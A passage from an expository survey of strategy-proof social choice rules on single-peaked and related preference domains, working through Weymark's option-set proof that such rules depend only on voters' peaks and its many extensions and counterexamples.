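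Lemma 1 is weaker than the tops-only property. It covers only groups whose members agree, and it describes which outcomes others can achieve after the group reports, not the final outcome. But it is enough to rule out gaps in option sets.

### Lemma 2: why one voter's report cannot leave a gap

Lemma 2 states that when one voter reports, the option set she leaves to the others is a closed interval. We already know it is closed, so we only need to show that it has no gaps.

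Suppose the range is [0, 10] and voter 1's peak is 9. Suppose that, after she reports her preference, the others can obtain 3 and 7 but nothing in between. We compare two profiles in which voter 1 has the same preference and every other voter's peak is 5.

| Preferences of the other voters | Their best point in their option set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| peak at 5, prefer 3 to 7 | 3 | 3 |
| peak at 5, prefer 7 to 3 | 7 | 7 |

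In both profiles the others agree on their best available point, so the rule selects it. They also agree that 5 is the best point in the whole range. By Lemma 1, voter 1's own option set is the same in both profiles. It contains 7 in the second profile, so it also contains 7 in the first.

When the others prefer 3 to 7, voter 1 therefore has some report that would give her 7, while her truthful report gives her 3. Her peak is 9, so she prefers 7 to 3 and would gain by lying. This means the rule is not strategy-proof.

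The argument works for any peak, not just 9. Her best point in the range always belongs to the others' option set, so it cannot lie inside the gap. She therefore strictly prefers the edge of the gap on the same side as her best point. If her peak were 1, for example, she would prefer 3, and she could manipulate the rule when the others preferred 7.

The proof assumes that the range is an interval when it places the other voters' peaks at 5. Because 3 and 7 are possible outcomes, 5 must be too, so these voters all have 5 as their best point in the range, even if they rank 3 and 7 differently. In a majority choice between 0 and 10, the range contains only those two points, and voters with a peak at 5 may differ on which is better, so Lemma 1 does not apply to them.

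The proof also needs two preferences that have the same peak but rank 3 and 7 in opposite orders. The domain of all single-peaked preferences contains such a pair for every gap. If voters could rank outcomes only by distance from their peaks, everyone with a peak at 5 would be indifferent between 3 and 7, and this step would fail.

### From one voter's report to the theorem

Lemma 3 extends the result to the reports of any group. Suppose there are three voters. After voter 1 reports, voters 2 and 3 face a strategy-proof rule for two people, and by Lemma 2 its range is an interval. We can therefore apply Lemma 2 to this two-person rule, which shows that once voter 2 has also reported, the option set of voter 3 is a closed interval. With more voters, we repeat this step until only one voter remains. Weymark takes this argument from Barberà and Jackson.

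The theorem now follows. Suppose one voter changes her preference but keeps the same peak, while all other reports stay the same. Her option set doesn't change, because it depends only on the others' reports. It is a closed interval [a, b], so under both preferences her best point in it is the median of a, b and her peak. A strategy-proof rule must give her that point, so the outcome doesn't change. If several voters change their preferences in this way, we apply the same argument to one voter at a time.

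For example, if a voter's peak is 4 and her option set is [6, 9], she gets 6 whether she prefers 2 to 7 or 7 to 2. The point 2 is not available to her, and every preference with a peak at 4 ranks 6 first in [6, 9].

The theorem also implies that a voter's option set depends only on the other voters' peaks. Lemma 1 gives a limited version of this for groups that agree, and the full version follows because outcomes depend only on peaks.

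The proof does not require preferences to be continuous. For example, a voter's satisfaction might drop abruptly when the outcome passes 6. Her best point in a closed option set is still either the closest point at or below her peak or the closest at or above it. The proof also works if the domain contains only the continuous single-peaked preferences, because we can choose R* and the two preferences in Lemma 2 to be continuous.

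Weymark's proof does not cover decisions about private goods, such as dividing hours of work among a group. If each person cares only about her own share, person 1 ranks whole divisions by what she gets and person 2 ranks them by what he gets. Their sets of admissible preferences therefore differ, so the steps in which everyone else reports the same R* are impossible. Sprumont's proof that a person's share depends only on her peak uses efficiency and the fixed total instead.

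### The tops-only property is equivalent to an interval range

Weymark proved in 2011 that the connection also holds in the other direction. If voters may report any single-peaked preference on a set A of at least two points on the line, a strategy-proof rule is tops-only exactly when its range is an interval of A. In the 2004 proof, "tops-only" refers to voters' best points in the range rather than in A, but the two definitions coincide for a strategy-proof rule with an interval range.

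To prove the new direction, suppose that the range of a strategy-proof rule is not an interval. Since the range is closed, it contains two points x and z with no other outcome between them, although some alternative y in A lies between them. Let everyone have the same preference, with its peak at y and x ranked above z. The rule then selects x, the best outcome in its range. If everyone instead has a preference with its peak at y that ranks z above x, the rule selects z. All the peaks are at y in both profiles, but the outcomes differ, so the rule is not tops-only.

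This argument works only if A contains an alternative in the gap. If 0 and 10 are the only alternatives, nobody can have a peak at 5. The range {0, 10} is then an interval of A, and the majority choice between the two is tops-only. The same rule stops being tops-only if we add 5 to A, even though it never selects 5.

Weymark's working paper uses the same idea to give another proof of Barberà and Jackson's theorem about ranges with gaps. We consider only preferences with a single best point in the range. If we ignore alternatives outside the range, these preferences are single-peaked on what remains. The range is then the whole set of alternatives, which is an interval of itself, so the outcome depends only on each voter's best point in the range. Restricting the domain does not shrink the range, since every outcome x still occurs when everyone likes x best.

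Efficiency also guarantees that a strategy-proof rule is tops-only. Every efficient rule is onto, so no separate assumption about the range is needed. A strategy-proof, tops-only rule can still be inefficient, for example if it is constant.

The equivalence allowed Weymark to restate Moulin's theorems for rules that take whole rankings. If the range is an interval, a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it is a min–max rule, and it is both strategy-proof and anonymous exactly when it is a median with n + 1 phantoms. Any rule that is strategy-proof, anonymous and efficient is a median with n − 1 phantoms. This last theorem of Moulin's needs no condition on the range, because it already assumes efficiency.

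The induction behind the min–max formula needs only a small change. It fixes the reports of the first n voters and uses the fact that the last voter's options form an interval [α(x), β(x)] that depends only on the other voters' peaks x. Moulin obtained this by restricting ballots to peaks. With whole rankings, Lemma 3 shows that the options form an interval, and the tops-only theorem shows that they depend only on x. The formula then follows as before.

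An interval range is a weaker assumption than Border and Jordan's unanimity. For example, it allows a constant rule and a rule that selects the lower of voter 1's peak and 8. Weymark's version also extends Sprumont's and Ching's results from closed intervals of the real line to any set of available points, such as a line with a section missing.

### Continuous preferences without single-peakedness

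To apply the method to another domain, we need a property that the range and every option set share. A voter's best point in any set with this property must depend only on her best point in the range. For single-peaked preferences, the property is that the set is a closed interval.

Weymark's second application is to the domain of Barberà and Peleg, where the alternatives may be any set with a measure of distance, such as the sites on a map, and voters may have any continuous preference. Weymark considers the profiles in which each voter has a single best outcome in the range. Otherwise, if a dictator were indifferent between two best sites, the rule could break the tie by using information about preferences beyond the voters' best outcomes.

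Weymark shows that every option set here is either a single point or the whole range, so closed intervals have no counterpart. If an option set contains at least two sites but leaves out some site b in the range, two voters who both like b best can differ on which available site comes next. Their shared top then does not determine which available site they like best. Single points and the whole range avoid this problem.

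Lemma 1 is easier to prove on this domain. Suppose voter 1 likes x best, and the others can obtain y after one of her reports but not after another with the same top. The others can all report a double-peaked preference that puts y first and has a second, lower peak at x. The outcome is then y after her first report and x after her second, and voter 1 prefers x. With single-peaked preferences this shortcut is usually unavailable, because a voter whose peak is y must prefer the points between x and y to x.

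For the counterpart of Lemma 2, suppose a town is choosing a site for a library and voter 1's best site in the range is c. Suppose also that after she reports, the others can obtain a and c but not b, which is also in the range. If they all like b best and a second, they get a. If they all like b best and c second, they get c. Their first choice is b in both cases, so by Lemma 1 voter 1 has the same options in both. She could therefore get c when the others' second choice is a, and she would lie to get it.

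So voter 1's report leaves the others either the whole range or a single site, which must be her best site because that site is always in their option set. Repeating the argument as in Lemma 3 shows that the reports of any group leave the others either one site or the whole range. Two preferences with the same best site in the range also have the same best site in either kind of option set, so the rule is tops-only on these profiles.

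With two voters and at least three possible sites, one more step shows that the rule is dictatorial. Suppose voter 2 has no choice when voter 1 likes a best, but can obtain any site when voter 1 likes b best. Let voter 2 like c best, and let voter 1 rank b first, a second and c third. If voter 1 tells the truth, the outcome is c. If she claims to like a best, the outcome is a, which she prefers to c. A strategy-proof rule must therefore either always give voter 2 no choice, which makes voter 1 the dictator, or always let him obtain any site, which makes voter 2 the dictator.

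This step requires a third site. Suppose only a and b are possible, and the rule selects b if both voters prefer it and a otherwise. Voter 2 cannot change the outcome when voter 1 prefers a, but can obtain either site when voter 1 prefers b. The rule is strategy-proof, and neither voter is a dictator.

### Separable preferences over several quantities

Weymark's method grew out of an earlier proof for decisions about several quantities at once. In *Strategy-proof social choice with continuous separable preferences*, Le Breton and Weymark (1999) studied voters with continuous, separable preferences and a unique ideal point. A voter's preference for each quantity need not be single-peaked, so she might prefer a library budget of either 2 or 9 to one of 5.

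When no quantity is limited, the range is assumed to be a "coordinate hyperplane", meaning that some quantities are fixed and the others can take any value. Option sets with more than one point also have this form.

For example, suppose voter 1 sets the parks budget and voter 2 sets the library budget. If voter 1's ideal point is (2, 8), voter 2 can obtain any point (2, t). If voter 2's ideal point is (8, 3), he likes (2, 3) best among these, however strongly he cares about parks and however he ranks other library budgets. His ideal point therefore determines his best available point.

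Option sets that limit a quantity to an interval would not work on this domain. Suppose voter 2 could obtain library budgets only between 4 and 9, and his ideal budget were 3. Without single-peakedness, his favorite available budget might be either 4 or 9, so his ideal budget would not determine the outcome.

The method also covers several domains already known to have the tops-only property, including separable quadratic preferences, multidimensional single-peaked preferences on a grid, and separable preferences over a list of yes-or-no decisions. The preference R* is sometimes harder to construct. With separable quadratic preferences, for instance, the argument for Lemma 1 does not work for every point y outside the option set, so the proof needs a carefully chosen y.

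Le Breton and Sen (1999), in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability*, proved a related result for strict preferences (those without ties). They showed that if the domain of separable preferences is rich enough, every strategy-proof rule decides each component separately. They also studied voters whose preferences are separable only between groups of components, and allowed these groups to differ between voters.

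### Option sets when the peak determines the preference

Every rule is tops-only if voters rank points by straight-line distance from their peaks, but option sets can still help identify the strategy-proof rules. Bordes and colleagues use option sets to prove that, in two or more dimensions, every onto rule that groups cannot manipulate is dictatorial.

Their proof begins with two voters choosing a point in the plane. The outcome must lie on the line segment between their peaks, because otherwise both could gain by misreporting together. If voter 1's peak is p, the geometry of distances leaves three possible option sets for voter 2: p alone, the whole plane, or a disk centred on p. A disk would be a compromise, letting voter 2 move the outcome a limited distance from p.

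A numerical example shows why this compromise fails. Suppose that when voter 1's peak is (0, 0), voter 2 can obtain any point within 3 units of that peak. If voter 2's peak is (10, 0), the outcome is (3, 0). If voter 1's peak is (−1, 0) instead, the outcome must still be (3, 0). If it were further left, voter 1 would gain by reporting (−1, 0) when her true peak was (0, 0). If it were further right, she would gain by reporting (0, 0) when her true peak was (−1, 0). So when she reports (−1, 0), voter 2's disk must have a radius of 4.

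Now suppose voter 2's peak moves to (0, 10). If voter 1 reports her true peak of (−1, 0), the outcome is on the edge of the larger disk, 4 away from her peak. If she reports (0, 0), the outcome is (0, 3), which is only about 3.16 away. She gains by lying, so voter 2's option set cannot be a disk.

So voter 2's option set must be either the point p or the whole plane, and it must be the same kind wherever voter 1's peak is. One of the two voters is therefore a dictator. Bordes and colleagues extend the result to more voters and more dimensions by induction. They must assume that groups cannot manipulate the rule, because individual strategy-proofness alone allows rules such as choosing the median peak separately in each dimension.

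## Ties, indifferent voters and symmetric preferences, 1998 to 2026

Weymark's proof rules out gaps in option sets because a voter whose report left a gap would strictly prefer one edge to the other, and at some profile she would lie to get the edge she prefers. But if she is indifferent between the edges, she has no reason to lie and the gap can remain.

### Preferences with a flat top

A preference is single-plateaued if the voter's best outcomes form an interval, called her plateau, and outcomes get strictly worse as they move away from it on either side. For example, an office worker's plateau may be the temperatures from 19 to 22 degrees. A single-peaked preference is the special case in which the plateau is a single point. On this larger domain, a rule is tops-only if its outcome depends only on the voters' plateaus.

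When preferences can have plateaus, a strategy-proof and onto rule need not be tops-only. Suppose there are two voters, and the rule selects whichever end of voter 1's plateau voter 2 prefers, or the lower end if he is indifferent. Voter 1 always gets one of her best points, and voter 2 gets the end he prefers if he has a preference, so neither can gain by lying. The rule is onto because voter 1 can have a single peak anywhere in [0, 10]. But if voter 1's plateau is [3, 7] and voter 2's peak is 5, the outcome depends on how voter 2 ranks 3 and 7, which his peak does not determine. An interval range therefore does not guarantee the tops-only property on this domain.

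Berga (1998), in *Strategy-proofness and single-plateaued preferences*, therefore assumed the property. Berga proved that the strategy-proof rules that use only plateaus are min–max rules combined with a suitable way of selecting points from the plateaus. The simplest way is to select the lower end of each plateau. With plateaus [1, 3], [4, 8] and [6, 9], the median rule then gives the median of 1, 4 and 6, which is 4. Nobody can gain by lying, because each voter faces a closed interval of options, and the option closest to any point of her plateau is one of the best for her.

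Some of Berga's rules use more than one point from each plateau. In an example from Berga and Moreno, three voters each contribute the lower end, midpoint and upper end of their plateaus, and the rule selects the eighth-lowest of the nine numbers. Suppose one voter has a single peak at 5, which counts three times, and the others have plateaus [3, 7] and [8, 10]. The numbers are 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, so the outcome is 9. If the third voter reports [7, 10] instead, her numbers are 7, 8.5 and 10, and the outcome is 8.5. Both outcomes lie in both of her plateaus, so she has changed the outcome without affecting her welfare under either preference. The rule is therefore not even weakly non-bossy, although its range is an interval.

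With single-peaked preferences, non-bossiness only excludes gaps in the range of a strategy-proof rule. Berga and Moreno prove that with plateaus it excludes every strategy-proof rule that is not constant. The argument against gaps now applies to any two outcomes, because a voter with the plateau [0, 10] is indifferent between all outcomes. If voters switch to that preference one at a time, the outcome never changes. Every profile leads to the same final profile, so they all have the same outcome.

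Berga and Moreno propose a weaker condition, plateau-invariance, that still excludes gaps. It requires the outcome to stay the same in two cases when a voter replaces one plateau with another:

- the outcome is inside the old plateau, not at its ends, and also belongs to the new one
- the outcome is the lower end of both plateaus, or the upper end of both

A strategy-proof and plateau-invariant rule cannot have a range that includes 3 and 7 but nothing in between. Suppose one did. Start from a profile that gives 3 and let a voter switch to the plateau [3, 4]. The outcome must stay at 3, which is now her only best point in the range, because she could get it with her old report. If she then switches to [3, 7], the lower end is the same, so the outcome is still 3. After every voter has done this, all plateaus are [3, 7] and the outcome is 3. But starting from a profile that gives 7 and going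 through [6, 7] leads to the same final profile with the outcome 7, which is a contradiction.

The converse is false, since the rule that selects the eighth-lowest number has an interval range but violates plateau-invariance. Plateau-invariance has also not replaced the tops-only assumption in the characterisation of these rules. Berga (2025), in *A note on strategy-proofness and single-plateaued preferences*, still assumes that the outcome depends only on plateaus, and shows how to construct the rules by adding one voter at a time.

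### Voters who can opt out

Indifference can also occur among bad outcomes. Cantala (2004), in *Choosing the level of a public good when agents have an outside option*, studies a public good that nobody has to use. If a swimming pool is too far away, a resident stays at home and doesn't care how much farther away it is. Her preference is single-peaked over the acceptable locations, and she is indifferent among all others.

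De and colleagues note that strategy-proofness and onto-ness do not imply the tops-only property on this domain either. Cantala replaces onto-ness with efficiency, and the strategy-proof rules that satisfy it are tops-only. They are the min–max rules whose outcome is always some voter's peak.

An example shows why efficiency excludes the other min–max rules. Suppose two voters have peaks at 2 and 9, and the rule places a pool at the median of their peaks and a phantom at 5. The pool is then at 5. If the first voter would use a pool only between 1 and 3, and the second only between 8 and 10, neither uses it. Moving it to 2 helps the first voter and makes no difference to the second, so 5 is inefficient. With ordinary single-peaked preferences, the move would hurt the second voter, so 5 would be efficient.

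### Voters who are indifferent among all points

De and colleagues add only one preference to the single-peaked domain, indifference among all points. A voter with this preference may be abstaining, or may reject every option but still take part in the procedure. On this domain, a rule is tops-only if its outcome depends only on which voters are indifferent and on the peaks of the others.

Adding this one preference is enough to break the theorem. On the scale from 0 to 10, their counterexample works as follows:

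- If voter 1 has a peak, the rule selects it.
- If voter 1 is indifferent and voter 2 strictly prefers 0 to 10, the rule selects 0.
- If voter 1 is indifferent and voter 2 does not strictly prefer 0 to 10, the rule selects 10.

The rule is onto because voter 1's peak can be anywhere. It is also strategy-proof. Voter 1 always gets a best point. Voter 2 affects the outcome only when voter 1 is indifferent, and then gets whichever of 0 and 10 he prefers. Nobody else has any influence. No group can make all its members better off by misreporting, because voter 1 can never gain and the others can change the outcome only through voter 2.

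But the rule is not tops-only. If voter 1 is indifferent and voter 2's peak is 5, the outcome is whichever of 0 and 10 voter 2 prefers. Voter 1's report of indifference leaves the others with the option set {0, 10}. Weymark's argument would exclude the gap between 0 and 10 if voter 1 preferred one of its edges.

The rule is also inefficient. If voter 2's peak is 5 and everyone else is indifferent, moving the outcome to 5 helps him and hurts nobody. If every voter had single-peaked preferences, onto-ness would guarantee efficiency, but here the tops-only property follows from efficiency and not from onto-ness.

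De and colleagues prove this by reducing the problem to the ordinary single-peaked domain. They start with a strategy-proof and efficient rule f and fix the set S of indifferent voters. If S contains everyone, only one profile is possible, so there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, they define a rule h that takes the remaining voters' single-peaked preferences and selects whatever f selects when the members of S report indifference.

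The rule h is strategy-proof because f is. It is also efficient. If some point were at least as good as h's outcome for all the remaining voters and better for one of them, the same would be true for the whole society, since the members of S are indifferent, and this would contradict the efficiency of f. Weymark's result for efficient rules therefore applies to h, so h depends only on the peaks. Any two profiles with the same indifferent voters and the same peaks lead to the same h, and so to the same outcome of f.

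The proof needs f to be efficient, not just onto, because h can fail to be onto even if f is. In the counterexample, f can select every point, but h can select only 0 and 10 when voter 1 is indifferent. The proof also needs the strong form of efficiency, which rules out any outcome that could be changed to help someone without hurting anyone. If efficiency ruled out only outcomes that could be changed to make everyone strictly better off, the counterexample would be efficient, since no change can benefit an indifferent voter.

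A strategy-proof and efficient rule may use a different min–max formula for each set of indifferent voters, but not every combination of formulas is strategy-proof. Suppose a rule for three voters picks the lowest peak when none of them is indifferent, but the highest of the remaining peaks when only voter 1 is. With peaks of 8, 4 and 9, the rule picks 4 if voter 1 tells the truth and 9 if she claims to be indifferent, so she gains by lying if she prefers 9 to 4. De and colleagues do not characterise all the strategy-proof combinations. They suggest that Berga's efficient rules, applied only to voters whose plateau is a single point or the whole interval, may be the complete class.

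### Target rules

De and colleagues obtain a complete description by strengthening strategy-proofness. A rule is pairwise strategy-proof if no voter can gain by lying alone, and no two voters can misreport together so that one gains and the other does not lose. The second condition matters because an indifferent voter can help someone else without making herself worse off.

They prove that, with three or more voters, a rule is onto and pairwise strategy-proof exactly when it is a target rule with a default. Such a rule has a fixed target x and default y. It selects x if x lies between the lowest and highest reported peaks, and otherwise the reported peak closest to x. If everyone is indifferent, it selects y. The table uses a target of 6 and a default of 3.

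| Reports of three voters | Outcome |
|---|---|
| peaks at 2, 4 and 9 | 6 |
| peaks at 2 and 4, one voter indifferent | 4 |
| peaks at 7 and 9, one voter indifferent | 7 |
| all indifferent | 3 |

In Moulin's terms, when k voters have peaks, a target rule selects the median of those k peaks and k − 1 phantoms placed at the target. The theorem does not assume efficiency or the tops-only property, but target rules satisfy both and are also anonymous.

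The proof first shows that the rule is efficient. If every voter has a peak, the usual argument for onto rules works. If some voters are indifferent, the proof starts from a profile in which they report the lowest peak among the others, then switches them to indifference one at a time. If a switch moved the outcome below the lowest peak or above the highest, the newly indifferent voter could return to her old report together with another voter, who would gain while she lost nothing. Efficiency then implies that the rule is tops-only.

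If one voter's peak is 0 and another's is 10, the outcome is some x that does not depend on a third voter's report. Suppose she could get 4 by reporting some peak and 6 by reporting indifference. Then, when she was truly indifferent, she could join the voter at 0 and lower the outcome to 4 by reporting that peak. If the two outcomes were swapped, she could join the voter at 10 and raise the outcome to 6 in the same way.

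The outcome is the same x whichever voters are at 0 and 10. With three voters, we can move from peaks (0, 0, 10) to (10, 0, 10) and then to (10, 0, 0). At each step, the two voters who keep their reports are at 0 and 10, so the outcome stays at x. For any other profile in which at least two voters have peaks, we start with two of them at 0 and 10 and move them to the lowest and highest peaks. The outcome stays at x unless one of these peaks passes x, in which case the outcome moves with it. If only one voter has a peak, efficiency requires the rule to select that peak.

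This excludes the ordinary median, although that rule is strategy-proof. With two voters' peaks at 0 and 10, the median of the three peaks is whatever point from 0 to 10 the third voter reports. If she is indifferent, she can give either of the other voters their best point without making herself worse off.

The argument needs a third voter, and the theorem fails with only two. De and colleagues give the rule that selects voter 1's peak if she has one, otherwise voter 2's peak, and 0 if both are indifferent. The two voters cannot manipulate it together, because unless both are indifferent, the outcome is the unique best point of one of them. But it is not a target rule, since peaks of (0, 10) give 0 and peaks of (10, 0) give 10, and a target rule would give the same outcome in both cases. If we add a third voter who is next in line, the rule is no longer pairwise strategy-proof, because an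 indifferent voter 1 can report voter 3's peak and the rule will select it instead of voter 2's.

Earlier papers derived target rules from efficiency and solidarity, the requirement that when circumstances change, the people who did not cause the change all gain or all lose. De and colleagues derive the same rules from incentive conditions alone.

### Symmetric preferences: the property holds but the range can have gaps

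Massó and Moreno de Barreda instead restrict the domain to symmetric preferences, which rank all points by their distance from the peak, so every rule is automatically tops-only.

A strategy-proof rule can now have gaps in its range, which the tops-only property usually rules out. Suppose a single voter gets whichever of 0 and 10 is closer to her peak, and gets 0 if her peak is 5. She never gets the worse of the two, so the rule is strategy-proof, but the outcome jumps from 0 to 10 as her peak passes 5.

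Weymark's argument against gaps fails for symmetric preferences because it uses two preferences that share a peak but rank the edges of the gap in opposite orders. Nehring and Puppe's general theorem does not cover this domain either, since it requires the domain to include some preferences that rank a point above one that is closer to the peak on the other side.

The jump must still come halfway between the two outcomes, because otherwise a voter whose peak is between the jump and the midpoint would gain by lying.

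Massó and Moreno de Barreda prove that every strategy-proof rule on this domain is a min–max rule, possibly with jumps of this kind. We can construct a rule with jumps by taking a min–max rule and removing from its range some non-overlapping open intervals that contain no parameter. If the min–max formula gives a point in a removed interval, the new rule selects the nearer edge. For example, if we remove the points between 3 and 7 from the range of the median rule, peaks of 2, 4 and 9 give 3, and peaks of 2, 6 and 9 give 7.

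Except when the formula gives the midpoint of a gap, these outcomes match those of Barberà and Jackson's rules for ranges with gaps. Their formula replaces each peak in a gap with the edge that the voter prefers. On the symmetric domain that is the nearer edge, which can be found from the peak alone. The town that can buy only a 25-metre or a 50-metre pool therefore no longer has to ask voters for more than their peaks. If the median peak is 35 metres, it buys the 25-metre pool.

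Ties occur only at midpoints, so it is possible to describe every tie-breaking method. In the example with the gap from 3 to 7, suppose the median peak is 5. If the rule selects 7, it must still select 7 after any voter raises her reported peak without changing the median. Otherwise someone could manipulate the rule. For example, if peaks of 2, 5 and 5 gave 7 but three peaks of 5 gave 3, the voter at 2 would report 5.

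For an anonymous rule, only the numbers of voters below, at and above 5 matter. With three voters, the possible combinations are (1, 2, 0), (0, 3, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 1). Exactly six tie-breaking methods satisfy the condition:

- always select 3
- select 7 only at (0, 2, 1)
- select 7 at (0, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1)
- select 7 at (0, 2, 1) and (0, 3, 0)
- select 7 everywhere except at (1, 2, 0)
- always select 7

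Barberà and Jackson had no such complete list for the full single-peaked domain.

An efficient rule cannot have gaps in its range, so requiring efficiency removes all the new rules. The anonymous rules that remain are Moulin's medians with n − 1 phantoms. But if only some points are feasible, a group may care only about efficiency among those. Massó and Moreno de Barreda show that, for any closed set of feasible points, the strategy-proof rules that are efficient among those points are exactly their rules with that set as the range.

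### Voters who want a facility far away

Some people want a prison or a landfill to be as far away as possible. Such preferences are single-dipped, meaning that the voter has one worst point, called her dip, and outcomes get better as they move away from it in either direction. Her best point on the interval is therefore 0 or 10. If all voters have strict single-dipped preferences and may report any of them, every strategy-proof rule has at most two possible outcomes.

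Whether the rule is tops-only depends on which two outcomes it can choose. If the rule is unanimous, they are 0 and 10, and each voter's top shows which she prefers. A majority vote between 3 and 7 is also strategy-proof, but it is not tops-only, because a voter with her dip at 5 may like 0 best and still prefer 7 to 3.

Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues study groups in which some voters have single-peaked preferences and others have single-dipped ones. For example, dog owners may want a dog park near them while some of their neighbours want it far away. The planner knows each voter's type, but not where her peak or dip lies. Every strategy-proof rule works in two steps. First, the peaks narrow the choice to one outcome or two adjacent outcomes in the rule's range. If two remain, the dips help decide between them.

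Suppose the park can be at 0, 5 or 10, and the two voters are a dog owner and a neighbour who dislikes dogs. If the owner reports a peak of 5, the rule selects 5. If she reports 0, the neighbour chooses between 0 and 5, and if she reports 10, he chooses between 5 and 10. The owner cannot gain by lying, because a truthful report never gives her anything worse than 5, and no other report gives her anything better than 5.

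Given the owner's peak, the neighbour's worst site determines the outcome of this rule, but his best site does not. If he likes 10 best, he may rank the sites 10, 5, 0 or 10, 0, 5. When the owner's peak is 0, the outcome is 5 in the first case and 0 in the second. In general, each single-peaked voter has to report her best point in the range, and each single-dipped voter his worst.

This result requires the planner to know the voters' types. If every voter may report any single-peaked or single-dipped preference, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility returns.

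### Rules that select an interval or a set

A group may also want to choose several points, such as a range of acceptable policies or a shortlist of sites. To define strategy-proofness, we then have to specify how voters compare sets, and this affects whether their peaks alone determine the choice.

In *On strategy-proofness and single-peakedness: median-voting over intervals*, Protopapas (2018) lets the outcome be a closed interval. A voter prefers one interval to another if its best and worst points are each at least as good for her as the other's, and at least one is better. Under this comparison, the strategy-proof rules that use only peaks are generalized medians, with one min–max rule for each end of the interval. For example, a rule might select everything from the lowest peak to the median peak, so peaks of 2, 4 and 9 give [2, 4].

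For rules that select a single point, Ching could replace the tops-only assumption with continuity. Protopapas shows that this is not always possible for rules that select intervals. Suppose, for example, that the interval always ends at 8 and voter 1 determines where it starts. It starts at the lowest point in [2, 3] that she likes at least as much as 8, or at 3 if there is no such point. If her peak is 5, the outcome is [2.4, 8] when she is indifferent between 2.4 and 8, and [2.8, 8] when she is indifferent between 2.8 and 8.

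The outcome changes although her peak stays the same. She has no reason to lie, because both intervals contain her peak and no available interval has a worst point that she prefers to 8. The starting point moves continuously if her preference does. However, the rule never selects anything below 2 or above 8. Protopapas proves that continuity can replace the tops-only assumption if the rule excludes no point in advance. For symmetric preferences, strategy-proofness and this condition on the range are enough to give the efficient generalized medians.

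Rodríguez-Álvarez (2025), in *Strategy-Proof Social Choice Correspondences and Single-Peaked Preferences*, treats the selected set as a shortlist from which a lottery picks the final outcome. Each alternative has a fixed initial probability, and the chances within a shortlist are proportional to these probabilities. Voters compare shortlists by expected utility. In this model, strategy-proofness and unanimity imply that a rule depends only on voters' peaks. Every such rule selects the outcomes of at most two min–max rules, for example the lowest and highest peaks. The proof turns each set-valued rule into a lottery rule and then applies an earlier characterisation of strategy-proof lottery rules.

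If all initial probabilities are equal, any two min–max rules can form such a pair. Otherwise, some pairs allow manipulation. Suppose the initial probability of 1 is three times that of 2 or 9, and the rule shortlists the lowest and highest peaks. If the peaks are 2 and 9, each is chosen with probability one half. If the voter at 2 reports 1 instead, the shortlist becomes {1, 9}, and 1 is chosen with probability three quarters. She gains if she likes 1 almost as much as 2. With unequal probabilities, the two min–max rules must therefore always select the same point, neighbouring points, or points from a stretch of the line where the probabilities are equal.

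Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains*, study rules that choose a set of alternatives when all voters have single-dipped preferences. They require that a rule select an alternative only if some voter likes it best, so on the scale from 0 to 10 the possible outcomes are {0}, {10} and {0, 10}. A voter who likes 0 best prefers {0} to {0, 10} and {0, 10} to {10}, because adding a worse point to a set makes it worse and adding a better one makes it better. Her best point therefore determines how she ranks all three outcomes.

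They prove that, under this requirement, a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it uses one system of winning groups to decide whether to include 0 and another to decide whether to include 10, with conditions that prevent an empty outcome. The outcome depends only on the voters' best points. An anonymous rule for ten voters might select {10} if at least seven like 10 best, {0} if fewer than four do, and both points otherwise. The theorem also holds for any larger domain in which every voter likes 0 or 10 best, however she ranks the points in between.

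## Finite sets of alternatives: which collections of rankings force the property

On the full single-peaked domain, every onto strategy-proof rule is tops-only, but many other domains are smaller or do not involve a line. In *Tops-only domains* (2011, circulated since 2009), Chatterji and Sen therefore asked which domains of strict rankings over a finite set of alternatives make every unanimous strategy-proof rule tops-only when all voters have the same domain.

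Results for finite sets of alternatives mostly assume minimal richness, meaning that every alternative is at the top of at least one admissible ranking. Without this assumption, some alternative might never be ranked first, and unanimity would never require the rule to choose it.

### A condition for two voters

Two alternatives x and y are connected if one admissible ranking has x first and y second, and another has y first and x second. Chatterji and Sen's condition for two voters, Property T, requires that in every admissible ranking, each alternative below the top be connected to some alternative ranked above it.

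The single-peaked rankings of four alternatives satisfy this condition. On the line a, b, c, d, there are eight of them.

| Top | Single-peaked rankings, best to worst |
|---|---|
| a | abcd |
| b | bacd, bcad, bcda |
| c | cbad, cbda, cdba |
| d | dcba |

The connected pairs are a and b, b and c, and c and d. For example, the rankings bcad and cbad connect b and c. In each of the eight rankings, every alternative below the top has a neighbour on the side towards the peak. The two are connected, and the neighbour ranks higher because the ranking is single-peaked.

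Zeng (2011) gives a proof that Property T is sufficient in *A Sufficient Condition for the Tops-Only Property of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions*. The proof considers a case in which voter 1 truly ranks some alternative z, connected to x, above x, and voter 2 can obtain x after voter 1 reports that ranking.

- Voter 2 can also obtain z. If he could not, he would get x when he ranked z first and x second. Voter 1 could then report a ranking with z on top, and unanimity would give z, which she prefers.
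- Any other report by voter 1 that lets voter 2 obtain z also lets him obtain x. If it did not, suppose he ranked x first and z second. Voter 1 would get x by telling the truth and z by making the other report, so she would lie.

Suppose voter 1's ranking is bcda and voter 2 can obtain d. By the first fact, voter 2 can also obtain c, which is connected to d, and b, which is connected to c. If voter 1 reports bacd instead, voter 2 can still obtain b by ranking it first, by unanimity. By the second fact, he can then obtain c, and therefore d. Property T guarantees such a chain from any alternative up to the top, so voter 2's option set depends only on voter 1's top. Since voter 2 always gets his best alternative in that set, nothing else in voter 1's ranking affects the outcome. The same argument applies with the voters exchanged.

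Chatterji and Sen also give an algorithm that constructs tops-only domains from connected graphs whose nodes are the alternatives. Property T suggests a simple version for two voters. It starts with a graph in which every alternative can be reached from every other, and admits every ranking in which each alternative after the first shares an edge with one ranked above it. Alternatives that share an edge are connected, because the domain includes rankings with either one first and the other second. Property T therefore holds, since each alternative after the first is connected to one ranked above it.

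If the graph is the line a, b, c, d, this procedure gives exactly the eight single-peaked rankings. If an edge joins every pair of alternatives, it gives all 24 rankings, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only dictatorial rules. Both domains are tops-only, although the first allows non-dictatorial rules such as the median.

### When the second choice is fixed

Suppose every admissible ranking with a on top has b second. A rule could then select voter 1's top, except that when her top is a, voter 2 chooses between a and b. This rule is unanimous, because if everyone's top is a, voter 2 chooses a.

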